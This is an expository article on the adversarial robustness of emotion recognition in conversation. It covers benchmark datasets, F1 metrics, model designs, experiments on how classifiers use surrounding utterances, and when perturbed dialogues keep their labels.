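# Adversarial robustness of emotion recognition in conversation when the local context is perturbed

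## Emotion recognition in conversation and adversarial examples

Emotion recognition in conversation (ERC) assigns one emotion label, such as joy, anger or neutral, to each utterance of a dialogue. In a transcript, an utterance is usually a sentence or a short turn. Most ERC models also use the neighbouring utterances, because people often express an emotion in words that mean little on their own. Changing one utterance may therefore change the label that a model gives to the next. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its labels correct when someone deliberately searches for small changes that mislead it. The main experiments on ERC date from 2020 and 2023 and used smaller models than those that now score best.

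### The task

*Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field's open problems, defines the input as a sequence of pairs (u₁, p₁), (u₂, p₂), …, (uₙ, pₙ), where uᵢ is the i-th utterance, a string of words, and pᵢ is its speaker. The model must give each uᵢ one label eᵢ from a fixed list of emotions.

The target utterance is the one whose emotion the model predicts. Its local context is the few utterances immediately before it and, in some models, after it. Distant context is the rest of the dialogue. A system that runs during a live conversation can use only earlier utterances as context.

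Short replies show why emotion recognition needs context. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) includes a scene from the sitcom *Friends* in which Joey assures his agent Estelle that he never left her. Estelle asks "Really?!" and Joey answers "Yeah!", which is labelled joy. In an invented variant, Estelle asks "So you've signed with somebody else?" and Joey answers "Yeah." Many readers would choose sadness for the same word. About 42% of the utterances in the MELD dataset, which the paper introduced, are shorter than five words, so the problem is common.

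### Four datasets

The four main benchmarks are English-language datasets. The oldest is IEMOCAP, from 2008. According to *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), the SAIL laboratory of the University of Southern California recorded about 12 hours of scripted and improvised dialogues between actors, with video, sound and facial motion capture. Ten speakers took part, always in pairs. Most researchers use six of IEMOCAP's labels: happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated.

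MELD is based on EmotionLines, an earlier text-only collection of *Friends* dialogues. Poria and colleagues removed dialogues that spanned two scenes, had three annotators label each utterance after watching its clip, and used the majority label. Agreement among annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.43, compared with 0.34 for EmotionLines and 0.4 for IEMOCAP. The labels are neutral and psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise.

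EmoryNLP also consists of *Friends* transcripts, but its labels are neutral, joyful, peaceful, powerful, sad, mad and scared. DailyDialog contains two-person exchanges from websites where learners practise everyday English, labelled with Ekman's six emotions or as neutral. Most of the counts below come from *Deep Emotion Recognition in Textual Conversations*, a survey by Pereira, Moniz and Carvalho (2022). *Supervised Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2023) gives the average numbers of speakers for MELD and EmoryNLP.

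| Dataset | Labels | Speakers per dialogue | Dialogues | Utterances | Utterances per dialogue | Neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 6 | 2 | 151 | 7,433 | 49.2 | 23.0% |
| MELD | 7 | 2.7 on average | 1,433 | 13,708 | 9.6 | 47.0% |
| EmoryNLP | 7 | 3.2 on average | 897 | 12,606 | 14.1 | 30.0% |
| DailyDialog | 7 | 2 | 13,118 | 102,879 | 7.8 | 83.2% |

Two sizes of EmoryNLP are in use. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) count 897 dialogues in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*. Hu and colleagues used 827 dialogues, with an average of 11.5 utterances and 3.2 speakers per dialogue.

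Dialogue length affects any claim about local context. Five neighbouring utterances make up a tenth of an average IEMOCAP dialogue but well over half of an average DailyDialog dialogue, where little distant context remains.

### Accuracy and the three F1 scores

Accuracy is the share of utterances that receive the right label. On a dataset where most utterances are neutral it flatters a model that has learned to answer "neutral" and not much else, so researchers usually report F1 scores. For a single emotion, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that emotion that are right. Recall R is the share of the utterances with that emotion that the model finds. The F1 of the class combines them:

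F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Seven labels give seven F1 scores, which researchers combine in different ways. *CLEAR* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on emotion in video conversations, gives the usual formulas for macro and weighted F1. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes. Weighted F1 is an average in which each class's score is weighted by its share of the test utterances. Micro F1 pools the hits and errors of all classes and computes one precision and one recall from the totals. If all classes are included, micro F1 equals accuracy, since each mistake is a false alarm for one class and a miss for another.

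These metrics can differ widely for the same classifier. If 83 of 100 utterances were neutral, the same proportion as in DailyDialog, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 83%. Its F1 would be 0.91 on neutral and zero on the other six emotions, giving a weighted F1 of 0.75 and a macro F1 of 0.13. Its micro F1 excluding the neutral class would be zero.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues gave four large language models the preceding dialogue and asked for an emotion label, without training them on the datasets. The best of the four on DailyDialog, Qwen-32B, reached a weighted F1 of 0.77, barely above the constant classifier's score. Its macro F1 of 0.41 shows that it recognised much more than the neutral class.

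For this reason, *Knowledge-Enriched Transformer for Emotion Detection in Textual Conversations* (2019) uses micro F1 without the neutral class for DailyDialog and weighted F1 for the other three datasets. The choice of metric changes the score even for a single model. On EmoryNLP, the model in *ERNetCL* (2023) scores 39.71 in weighted F1 and 44.21 in micro F1 (papers often report F1 on a scale of 100). On DailyDialog, it scores 53.09 in macro F1 and 60.05 in micro F1 without the neutral class.

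Weighted F1 can also hide a model's failure on a whole class. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, M2FNet, a 2022 model, has a weighted F1 of 66.71 on MELD but an F1 of 3.45 on fear. Only 50 of the 2,610 test utterances are labeled fear, so the class gets about 2% of the weight in weighted F1, compared with a seventh in macro F1.

### How the models work

Most ERC models from before the large language models work in two stages. First an encoder turns the words of each utterance into a vector, a list of numbers, without access to the rest of the dialogue. Then a context module takes the whole series of vectors and computes a second vector for each utterance, which depends on its neighbours too. In symbols:

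vᵢ = encoder(uᵢ)

cᵢ = context(v₁, …, vₙ)

probabilities of the emotions = softmax(W cᵢ + b)

W and b are numbers that the model learns in training, and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Hu and colleagues follow this plan closely. They first train RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, to classify single utterances, then freeze it and keep the vector it produces for each utterance. Their context module has two parts, one running over the whole dialogue and one over each speaker's utterances separately.

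The second line matters most to an attacker. Altering utterance 4 leaves the vector v₅ unchanged but can change c₅, and with it the label of utterance 5.

Five models of this period recur in the literature:

- bcLSTM (2017) runs a long short-term memory network, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains from step to step, over the utterance vectors in both directions.
- DialogueRNN (2019) uses gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the same network, to track the state of each speaker, the dialogue as a whole and the course of the emotions.
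- DialogueTRM handles the context with a Transformer, a network that relates all positions of a sequence to one another directly, and also combines text with sound and images.
- TodKat (2021) adds commonsense knowledge and a topic-detection task to a Transformer.
- CoG-BART (2022) builds on the pretrained language model BART and trains it with two extra objectives, one that draws utterances with the same emotion together and one that has the model generate a response.

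The later designs were not always better. In their survey, Pereira and colleagues report F1 scores on IEMOCAP of 54.95 for bcLSTM and 62.75 for DialogueRNN. Hu and colleagues list CoG-BART above TodKat on IEMOCAP (64.87 to 61.33) but below it on MELD (63.82 to 65.47).

### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Large pretrained models fine-tuned for the task have since achieved the best results. In the tables of Zhu and colleagues, which include papers from 2026, their own system, CLEAR, has the highest weighted F1 on IEMOCAP, at 77.07. It starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. They adapt this model to each dataset by training a small set of added weights and keeping the original ones fixed.

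The adapted model receives the target utterance, up to ten preceding utterances, four images of the speaker's face and a written description of the voice. Zhu and colleagues take the model's internal state just before the answer, add separate text and sound features of the target utterance, and train a classifier on the combination. They use this classifier's prediction instead of the label that the model would write out.

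On MELD, the top score in the same tables is 71.90, from DialogueLLM (2025), a language model tuned on dialogue context and emotion knowledge. CLEAR scores 70.07. Progress on MELD has been slow, since InstructERC, a tuned language model from 2023, already scored 69.15. The team behind one of the compared models compiled the tables and copied many of the other models' scores from their original papers, so the tables are a reasonable guide to the field but not an official ranking.

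*Who, When, and What* (Shi, Li and Toda, 2025) reports a higher F1 of 80.06 on IEMOCAP using speech and text, but on the easier task of classifying four emotions instead of six.

Untuned models score well below CLEAR on MELD, where CLEAR has a macro F1 of 57.46. In *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), the best untuned speech model has a macro F1 of 43.33 on MELD, and Gemma3-27b, using only text, has 47.32. The text-only model beats every speech baseline, which suggests that most of MELD's usable signal is in the words. MELD is therefore a natural dataset for testing changes of wording. However, the comparison tables in *CLEAR* contain only scores on unchanged test data, so they do not show how the leading models behave under attack.

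### Adversarial examples and how to score them

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, called a perturbation, that was deliberately searched for to make the model err while the correct label is meant to stay the same. A typical attack starts from an utterance that the model labels correctly. It tries a candidate change, calls the model (a query) to see how far its confidence in the correct label has dropped, and keeps the change if it helps. It repeats these steps until the predicted label changes or the attack reaches its limit.

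The condition on the label excludes many changes to the context. Replacing Estelle's "Really?!" with the question about signing elsewhere might well change a model's answer for "Yeah" from joy to sadness, but the correct answer would change too, so the model would not have made a mistake.

The perturbation budget is the limit on how large the change can be. For text, it can be a share of the words, such as 25%. Hu and colleagues instead perturb the model's internal representation by adding a vector r whose length must stay below a fixed value ε. They look for the r within this limit that raises the model's error most. The resulting representation may not correspond to any actual sentence.

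A target-only attack may change only the target utterance, while a joint attack may also change its context. The difference is large for short utterances. A budget of 25% of words allows two changes in an eight-word utterance, one in a four-word utterance, and none in "Yeah" unless the attacker rounds up. If the same budget covers a local context of forty words, the attacker can change ten.

Three metrics measure an attack's outcome. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged test data. After-attack accuracy is accuracy on the same data after the attack has changed it. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack makes wrong.

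Suppose that a dialogue has ten utterances and that a model labels eight of them correctly, for a clean accuracy of 80%. The attack ignores the two existing errors and takes each of the other eight as its target in turn, starting every time from the unchanged dialogue. It succeeds with six. The model now has two correct labels out of ten, an after-attack accuracy of 20%, and the attack success rate is six out of eight, or 75%. As long as the attack leaves existing errors alone, the three are tied together:

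attack success rate = (clean accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / clean accuracy

A weaker model that starts with five correct labels and loses three also has an after-attack accuracy of 20%, but the attack's success rate against it is only 60%. The two measures can therefore rank models differently.

### Uses, and who could alter the input

In their survey, Poria and colleagues list several applications of emotion recognition in conversation: mining opinions on social media, psychological analysis in health care, detecting frustration in students, and analyzing interviews and legal trials. They also describe dialogue systems that adjust their replies to the user's emotion, such as a medical chatbot. Zhu and colleagues consider video calls and livestreams, where a system could pick out the emotionally charged segments.

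Any participant in a conversation could tamper with such a system through the wording of their own messages, though this is an inference from how the input is produced, not from recorded incidents. Each message is first a target utterance and then part of the local context for the replies that follow. In a support chat where software is used to detect angry customers, the employee writes much of the context used to classify the customer's messages. In a public thread, a stranger can post a message directly before someone else's.

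Changing other people's words takes more access than changing one's own. A platform operator or a transcription service would have that access, as would someone who had broken into either. A participant who never sees the classifier's output cannot query it, and would have to prepare the wording on another model and hope that it also works on the classifier.

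## What models take from the surrounding utterances

The utterances around a target can help a classifier by supplying the facts that give a reply like "Yeah" its meaning, or by showing the mood of the conversation. In *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*, Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020) ran many tests to find out what their models used.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of influence on a speaker's emotion. Speakers influence themselves, since a person who is angry now will probably still be angry a minute later. Psychologists call this emotional inertia. Speakers also influence each other, by provoking, comforting or mirroring the other person's mood. One IEMOCAP dialogue in the paper shows both. A woman who has been out of work for a long time wants encouragement, and the man she talks to answers with sarcasm. He stays nonchalant throughout, while her frustration turns to anger.

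Both kinds of influence can come from local or distant context. Ghosal and colleagues expected distant context to help mostly when a speaker refers back to something said much earlier, but on IEMOCAP it mattered considerably more than they expected.

### How much context adds

The simplest way to measure the effect of context is to compare a classifier that reads only the target utterance with one that also reads its neighbours. Ghosal and colleagues built their context-free classifier from GloVe's pretrained word vectors and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans runs of one to three words and condenses the utterance into a single vector. Their contextual version ran bcLSTM over these utterance vectors and added each utterance's original vector back in just before classification. On IEMOCAP, weighted F1 averaged over 20 training runs rose from 52.04 for the GloVe CNN to 61.74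 for bcLSTM. A version that reads only earlier utterances scored 59.10, so a live system could get nearly three quarters of the gain.

A stronger encoder did not make up for missing context. Without context, replacing the GloVe CNN with RoBERTa-base raised F1 on IEMOCAP by only two points, to 54.12. Adding bcLSTM, which uses the surrounding utterances, to RoBERTa-base raised F1 to 62.72.

On DailyDialog, by contrast, a better encoder helped slightly more than context. Replacing the context-free GloVe CNN with bcLSTM raised macro F1 over the six non-neutral emotions from 36.87 to 39.27, while replacing it with a context-free RoBERTa classifier raised the score to 40.02. Single runs of the GloVe models had a standard deviation of 2.88 points on this dataset, so differences of about a point mean little.

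Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison on three datasets in 2023. They replaced their context module with a small feed-forward network that processes one utterance vector at a time, and kept the same frozen RoBERTa-large vectors as input. Both versions in the table below use ordinary training, without the adversarial training the paper proposes. The scores are weighted F1, averaged over five runs.

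| Dataset | With context module | Without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 68.17 | 52.99 | 15.18 |
| MELD | 65.64 | 64.65 | 0.99 |
| EmoryNLP | 38.65 | 37.74 | 0.91 |

The loss on MELD is small but probably real, because the standard deviations are only 0.14 and 0.12. The difference on EmoryNLP is less certain, because the contextual model varied by 0.62 between runs.

Without context, RoBERTa-large scores 52.99 on IEMOCAP, less than a point above the GloVe CNN's 52.04, although it is a far larger and better encoder. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different set-ups, but it suggests that the words of a single IEMOCAP utterance hold only limited information about its label, even for a strong encoder. On MELD, most of the information the contextual model can use is already in the target utterance.

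Dialogue length could explain why context helps more on IEMOCAP than on MELD, since the average IEMOCAP dialogue is five times as long. In *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation*, Jeong and Nyamathi (2026) measured the effect of context length by giving a model the K utterances before the target and raising K from 0 to 200. The model combined frozen vectors from Sentence-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa tuned to represent whole sentences, with a forward-only LSTM. On IEMOCAP with six labels, the average weighted F1 over ten runs was 52.35 at K = 0, 62.80 at K = 10, 64.77 at K = 30 and 63.72 at K = 200. Nearly all of the gain came from the nearest 10 to 30 utterances. On MELD, the same kind of model scored 59.22 at K = 0, 58.90 at K = 5 and 59.07 at K = 10.

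According to Jeong and Nyamathi, the benefit of context levels off immediately on MELD because its dialogues are short. Length cannot fully explain this, since even one neighbouring utterance helps on IEMOCAP. Adding a single preceding utterance as context raised the F1 of Shi and colleagues' text model on four-label IEMOCAP from 69.61 to 72.76. The effect was larger in speech. *Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context* (2026) reports that five seconds of surrounding speech, about the length of an average utterance, raised accuracy averaged over the emotions from 68.38% to 76.40% on IEMOCAP, and that 25 seconds gave the best result, 79.08%. The same method brought no significant improvement on MELD with a short window. If one neighbouring utterance helps on IEMOCAP and several barely help on MELD, the neighbouring utterances must differ in more than their number.

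The benefit also depends on the emotion. In the four-label version of Jeong and Nyamathi's experiment, context raised F1 on IEMOCAP by about 22 points for sad, 16 for happy and 8 for angry. They suggest that angry utterances often contain accusations or swearing, which a model can recognise without context, while a sad speaker may say only "I see" or "I guess". This pattern did not hold on MELD, where anger gained the most (2.8 points).

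### Removing part of the dialogue

To find out which part of the context a model relies on, Ghosal and colleagues trained bcLSTM on full dialogues, then tested it after deleting a chosen part of the context for each target utterance and leaving the target intact. They trained these models one target at a time, which allows a different deletion for each target and explains why the full-dialogue score on IEMOCAP is 61.9 here and not 61.74. The last row of the table shows the GloVe CNN, which they scored alongside these models. IEMOCAP scores are weighted F1 and DailyDialog scores are macro F1, so only differences within a column are comparable.

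| Context available at test time | IEMOCAP | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 61.90 | 41.16 |
| All but the nearest five on each side | 57.64 | 34.79 |
| Only the nearest five on each side | 57.31 | 40.74 |
| No earlier utterances | 53.86 | 35.69 |
| No later utterances | 52.56 | 39.37 |
| Context-free classifier | 51.08 | 38.72 |

On DailyDialog, removing the ten nearest utterances lowered performance by 6.4 points, while removing all other context lowered it by 0.4. This gap may not show a particular dependence on local context, because the dialogues are so short that the first deletion removes nearly all context and the second removes almost none. In a dialogue of eight utterances, about the average for this dataset, removing five on each side leaves the third to sixth utterances with no context and the other four with only one or two distant neighbours.

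IEMOCAP dialogues are long enough to compare the effects of nearby and distant utterances. Removing the ten nearest utterances lowered performance by 4.3 points, and removing the rest lowered it by 4.6. As a group, the distant utterances therefore matter as much as the nearby ones, but each contributes less on average because there are usually about forty of them.

These figures mix two effects. Removing part of the dialogue takes information away from the model, and it also produces a kind of input that was absent from training. The second effect shows on DailyDialog, where bcLSTM without its nearest neighbours scored 34.79, below the 38.72 of a classifier trained without context. To separate the two effects, Ghosal and colleagues also trained models on the same partial dialogues that they used for testing. On IEMOCAP, these models scored 59.31 with only distant context and 58.62 with only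 local context, which is 8.2 and 7.5 points above the context-free classifier. The full dialogue added 10.8 points, well below the 15.7 that the two separate gains add up to. This means that much of what the model learns from one part of the dialogue is also available in the other.

That overlap explains an apparent conflict with Jeong and Nyamathi, who found that the nearest 10 to 30 utterances were enough. Because they always added the nearest utterances first, their experiment shows that distant context adds little to local context, but it doesn't test whether distant context could replace local context. The results of Ghosal and colleagues indicate that it largely can, at least for bcLSTM on IEMOCAP.

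On DailyDialog, removing all earlier utterances lowered the score three times as much as removing all later ones. On IEMOCAP, the later utterances were slightly more useful than the earlier ones, which is a problem for live systems because they don't have access to later utterances. Ghosal and colleagues recovered part of this loss by hiding the later utterances during training too, which raised the score with earlier utterances alone from 52.56 to 56.66.

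### The order of the utterances

Ghosal and colleagues put the utterances of each dialogue in random order to test whether models rely on how each turn answers the last. A model that does should get little use from a shuffled dialogue. When they shuffled only the test dialogues, weighted F1 on IEMOCAP fell from 61.74 to 57.63 and macro F1 on DailyDialog fell from 39.27 to 34.58. When they also shuffled the training dialogues, the scores were 59.82 and 37.69.

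The IEMOCAP score of 59.82 is the more informative of the two, because it shows that a model that had never been given a dialogue in its original order kept about four fifths of the benefit of context. Most of what bcLSTM uses from an IEMOCAP dialogue must therefore be information that does not depend on utterance order, such as how much anger or sadness the conversation contains overall. Adding a training task in which the network had to recover the original order did not help (59.47).

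The same architecture can depend heavily on utterance order when the task requires it. Ghosal and colleagues also trained bcLSTM on MultiWOZ, a dataset of requests to a booking system, to recognise what the user wants. Shuffling the utterances within the test dialogues only lowered F1 from 96.14 to 67.91.

### One speaker at a time

Deleting one person's turns can separate the two kinds of influence on a speaker. Ghosal and colleagues did this for both two-person datasets, giving the model the target utterance with either the same speaker's other utterances or the other person's utterances.

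| Context | IEMOCAP, weighted F1 | DailyDialog, macro F1 | DailyDialog, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both speakers | 61.74 | 39.27 | 52.77 |
| Target speaker only | 63.73 | 39.99 | 52.39 |
| Other speaker only | 56.45 | 35.93 | 52.81 |

Deleting everything the other person said improved bcLSTM's score on IEMOCAP by two points, while deleting the target speaker's own turns lowered it by more than five. A good model of conversation would use the other person's words when they helped and ignore them otherwise, so deleting them should never improve its score. Ghosal and colleagues treat the improvement as a weakness of bcLSTM, which does not track who is speaking. They attribute it to IEMOCAP speakers' tendency to stay in one emotion, a signal that the other person's turns blur.

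On DailyDialog, removing the target speaker's own turns lowered macro F1 by more than three points but left weighted F1 unchanged. The loss was probably concentrated in the rare emotions, to which macro F1 gives more weight.

Knowing who is speaking may help even without much context. Shi and colleagues gave their text model a vector describing the speaker, and F1 on four-label IEMOCAP rose from 69.61 to 72.53, nearly as much as when they added the preceding utterance instead. With both, F1 was 76.45. Because they computed the speaker vector from a voice recording, some of the gain may come from the speaker's tone rather than their identity.

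### Label copying

IEMOCAP speakers tend to stay in one mood. Ghosal and colleagues list the most common pairs of labels on successive utterances by the same speaker in the training and validation dialogues. The top five pairs all repeat a single label (frustrated, neutral, sad, angry or excited), and together they make up 65% of all such pairs. When the second utterance comes from the other speaker, the same five repetitions still account for 50%. If the labels were in random order, only about 19% of pairs would match, based on Jeong and Nyamathi's label counts.

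In IEMOCAP, an utterance often has the same emotion label as the speaker's previous one, a pattern Ghosal and colleagues call label copying. On the test dialogues, a rule that repeated the true label of the speaker's previous utterance would be right at least 68% of the time. A classifier doesn't have the true labels of neighbouring utterances, but it can estimate them from the wording and favour the same label. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the pattern to IEMOCAP's scripts and scenarios, which its creators chose to bring out strong emotion.

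DailyDialog also has many repeated emotions, but almost all are neutral. Neutral followed by neutral makes up about 76% of same-speaker pairs, while happiness followed by happiness makes up only 5%. Since the metric for DailyDialog leaves out the neutral class, copying the speaker's previous emotion does little to raise a model's score.

A high rate of repetition does not prove that a model exploits it, so Ghosal and colleagues tested this by replacing the context. They trained bcLSTM on unaltered dialogues. At test time, they kept the target utterance but replaced each neighbour within a window on both sides with an utterance from another dialogue. The new utterance had the same emotion label as the one it replaced in one condition and a different label in the other. In a milder variant, they kept the neighbour and appended the new utterance to it.

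If the target utterance comes in the middle of a quarrel, surrounded by angry utterances, the same-emotion condition replaces those utterances with angry lines from a dozen unrelated quarrels, and the different-emotion condition replaces them with a mix of sad, neutral and excited lines. Neither version makes sense as a conversation, so a model that relied on meaning should do badly on both.

| Change to the context | IEMOCAP, window 5 | IEMOCAP, window 10 | IEMOCAP, window 50 | DailyDialog, window 5 |
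|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.90 | 61.90 | 61.90 | 41.16 |
| Same emotion, added | 61.50 | 61.03 | 61.36 | 34.30 |
| Same emotion, replaced | 61.31 | 59.92 | 59.97 | 30.06 |
| Different emotion, added | 52.77 | 50.21 | 47.01 | 32.80 |
| Different emotion, replaced | 47.10 | 38.87 | 33.86 | 27.68 |

A window of 50 utterances on each side covers most of an average IEMOCAP dialogue. Replacing nearly the whole conversation with unrelated utterances of matching emotion lowered the model's score by less than two points. Utterances of a different emotion lowered it by 28 points to 33.86, far below the 51.08 of the classifier that sees only the target. The surrounding emotion often overrode the target's own words, which had not changed. Reversing the sentiment of the neighbours' wording, a gentler change than replacing them, also lowered the score.

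The results were different on DailyDialog, where replacing neighbours with lines of the same emotion lowered the score by 11 points, and changing the emotion too lowered it by only 2.4 more. The model evidently used the content of the original neighbours, or at least their fit with the target. Both scores were also below that of the context-free classifier, so unrelated text was worse than no context. Label copying therefore poorly describes what bcLSTM learned from DailyDialog, although it fits what the model learned from IEMOCAP well.

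Copying neighbouring labels may not fully explain how models use context on IEMOCAP. Ghosal and colleagues added a conditional random field to their models, a final layer that learns which labels tend to follow each other and chooses the labels of a whole dialogue jointly. Adding it to bcLSTM changed the IEMOCAP score only from 61.74 to 61.62, which they attribute to the LSTM having already learned this simple pattern. But the layer did not significantly improve the GloVe CNN either, and it should have if copying were the full explanation, because that model had no other way to learn from neighbouring labels. Perhaps bcLSTM relies less on copying one neighbour than on gathering emotional wording from many utterances, which would also fit its tolerance of shuffling and the value of distant context.

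A model that relies on emotional continuity should do worse where the emotion changes, and bcLSTM did on IEMOCAP. Ghosal and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 61.9 overall, compared with 52.01 on utterances whose label differs from that of the same speaker's previous utterance and 52.37 where it differs from that of the other speaker's previous utterance. Such changes are common, with 13 within a speaker and 22 between speakers in an average test dialogue of 52 utterances. Some of the drop may have another cause, since a change of emotion can be hard for any model to recognise.

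On IEMOCAP, F1 was 62.22 when one speaker was positive and the other answered negatively, or the reverse, which is no worse than the overall score. When a single speaker switched between positive and negative, F1 was 51.98. Each kind of switch occurs only about once per dialogue, and the test set has 31 dialogues, so both scores depend on a few dozen utterances.

On DailyDialog, the model scored higher at emotion changes (44.23 within a speaker and 47.77 between speakers) than it did overall (41.16). The comparison is loose because these utterances contain a different mix of emotions from the full test set, but it gives no sign that the model depended on repetition there.

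Label copying may also explain part of the difference between IEMOCAP and MELD. A long run of one emotion gives a classifier many chances to guess the mood, and the words of any single utterance add little. This is conjecture, because Ghosal and colleagues did not test multi-party dialogues. They expected such dialogues to be harder in other ways, since it is less clear who is addressing or referring to whom.

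### Large language models and dialogue history

A large language model receives the dialogue as text in its prompt, so its developer decides how much history to include. According to *DiaRelay* (2026), developers who fine-tune such models for ERC commonly include a fixed number of utterances before the target. CLEAR takes up to ten and cannot use anything earlier. *DiaRelay* proposes a constant-size memory that carries emotional cues forward after an utterance has left this window. Ben Khalifa and colleagues instead gave their untuned models every preceding turn, with its speaker's name, because of earlier evidence that history helps.

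With language models, the benefit of context again depends on the dataset. In *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition*, Wang, Feng and Narayanan (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-8B, without training it on the task, to choose between happy, sad, neutral and angry. They included 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 preceding utterances. On IEMOCAP, macro F1 rose from 0.465 without context to 0.536 with five utterances, and levelled off at about 0.567 from ten onwards. On MELD and EmoryNLP, macro F1 was highest without context, at 0.576 and 0.547 respectively, and fell to about 0.5 on both with ten utterances.

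The drop would be notable if it is real, because it would mean that history harms the model's performance. But part of it may come from how Wang and colleagues counted answers. They recorded any emotion outside the four options as neutral, and they suspect that the model gave such answers more often when the prompt contained less context. Because 57% of the utterances in their MELD test set are neutral, many of these answers would count as correct by chance, which would inflate the score without context.

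On IEMOCAP the same rule would have the opposite effect. Only 24% of its utterances are neutral, so most stray answers would count as errors and the score without context would be too low. The actual difference between the datasets may therefore be smaller than the published one. Wang and colleagues also tested only one model, which is small by 2026 standards.

Models that take audio input show a similar split. *OmniVox* (2025) tested such models without fine-tuning, giving them up to 12 preceding turns. All of them improved with context on IEMOCAP, where Gemini's weighted F1 rose from 45.9 with no preceding turns to 53.1 with four. On MELD, Gemini and its smaller version, Gemini-Lite, improved with context, GPT-4o-Audio fell from its no-context score of 51.3, and Phi-4-multimodal barely changed.

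Longer history may still be useful on IEMOCAP. *Dynamic Parameter Memory* (2025) compares two speech models built on Llama, one with a context window of about 4,000 tokens (the units of text or audio a model processes) and one with a window of 32,000. Recorded speech takes many tokens, so the smaller window could not hold a long dialogue. The larger-window model scored 1.3 to 6.0 points higher across all three metrics. The models also used different versions of Llama, so the window may not account for the whole difference.

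By 2026, experiments with several kinds of model had shown that context helps a great deal on IEMOCAP and little or unreliably on MELD, but they had not established why. A longer window would help a language model on IEMOCAP whether it understood the conversation or merely detected that everybody sounds angry, so varying the window length cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Ghosal and colleagues applied the replacement test only to bcLSTM, but it could be run on a language model just by editing the prompts. There is some reason to expect a different outcome, because a model that wasn't trained on IEMOCAP can't have learned from its labels that they repeat from one utterance to the next, although it may have learned from ordinary conversation that moods persist. That reason doesn't apply to models fine-tuned on IEMOCAP, which get the best scores on it.

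Unrelated text can also disturb a language model's judgement of emotion. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) describes an experiment outside ERC in which GPT-OSS 20B and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions from a test of emotional understanding. Placing sampled conversations with other users before each question substantially lowered both models' scores. Unlike the neighbouring utterances in an ERC prompt, these conversations were not part of the situation the model had to judge. A drop caused by irrelevant history is a different failure from label copying. To tell the two apart, a replacement test on a language model would have to compare lines of matching and different emotion, as the test on bcLSTM did.

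## When a changed dialogue should keep its emotion label

If bcLSTM gives an utterance a new label because the neighbouring utterances have changed, the new label is a mistake only if the old one is still correct. Attack experiments usually keep the original label on the assumption that it still applies, and count any other prediction as an error.

Let D be the original dialogue and D′ the changed one. Let f be the label that the model gives the target utterance, and y the correct label. The model is wrong about the changed dialogue if

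f(D′) ≠ y(D′)

but the experiment checks whether

f(D′) ≠ y(D)

The two tests are the same if y(D′) = y(D). If the change alters the correct label, scoring against the original label counts a model as fooled when it recognises the new emotion and as robust when it misses it.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful attack as a change that fools the model and meets certain constraints. It proposes four: the change should keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, leave most characters unchanged and not look suspicious to a reader. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose.

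A change that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label, but either can stay the same without the other. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English. Changing "I lost my keys and I'm furious" to "I lost my wallet and I'm furious" alters the meaning, but the emotion is still anger.

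### Four kinds of change

The table shows invented changes to the utterance "I'm so happy for you", whose label is joy.

| Kind of change | Example | Correct label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural noise | "I'm so happy four you", from a speech recogniser | Nearly always joy |
| Random corruption | "I'm os happy for yuo", with letters swapped at random | Usually joy |
| Worst-case edit that keeps the meaning | "I'm so glad for you", chosen because the model gets it wrong | Joy |
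| Edit that alters the evidence | "I'm so sorry for you" | Sadness |

*FATRER* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on making ERC models more robust, contrasts adversarial examples with speech recognition errors. A speech recogniser's errors don't depend on the emotion classifier, so testing on them measures the classifier's average performance. The classifier could handle many such errors and still fail on a wording that an attacker would search for.

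Ghosal and colleagues used the word "attack" more loosely. In one test they hid three or four words per utterance and used RoBERTa to fill each gap with the most likely word. In another they misspelled the same number of words. They chose general-purpose changes so they could compare several tasks. Because they did not search for the most damaging changes, both tests are closer to random corruption.

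They call the gap-filling method paraphrasing, but a word that fits a gap need not mean the same as the original. Both "happy" and "sorry" fit in "I'm so ___ for you". In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the 30 most likely words that BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, proposed for each gap in news stories. On average, only 0.08 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and 0.06 were antonyms. Some of the utterances that RoBERTa rewrote may therefore have expressed a different emotion from the originals.

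### Hard cases

Replacing "I'm furious about this" with "I'm annoyed about this" weakens the emotion. In MELD, the label would probably still be anger. IEMOCAP has separate labels for angry and frustrated, and many readers would change the label from angry to frustrated. The same edit could therefore be a valid attack on a MELD model but not on an IEMOCAP model.

Real attacks make much larger changes than this. TextFooler, which replaces words with others of supposedly similar meaning, turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues list this as a change of meaning. The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might well label the new text negative too.

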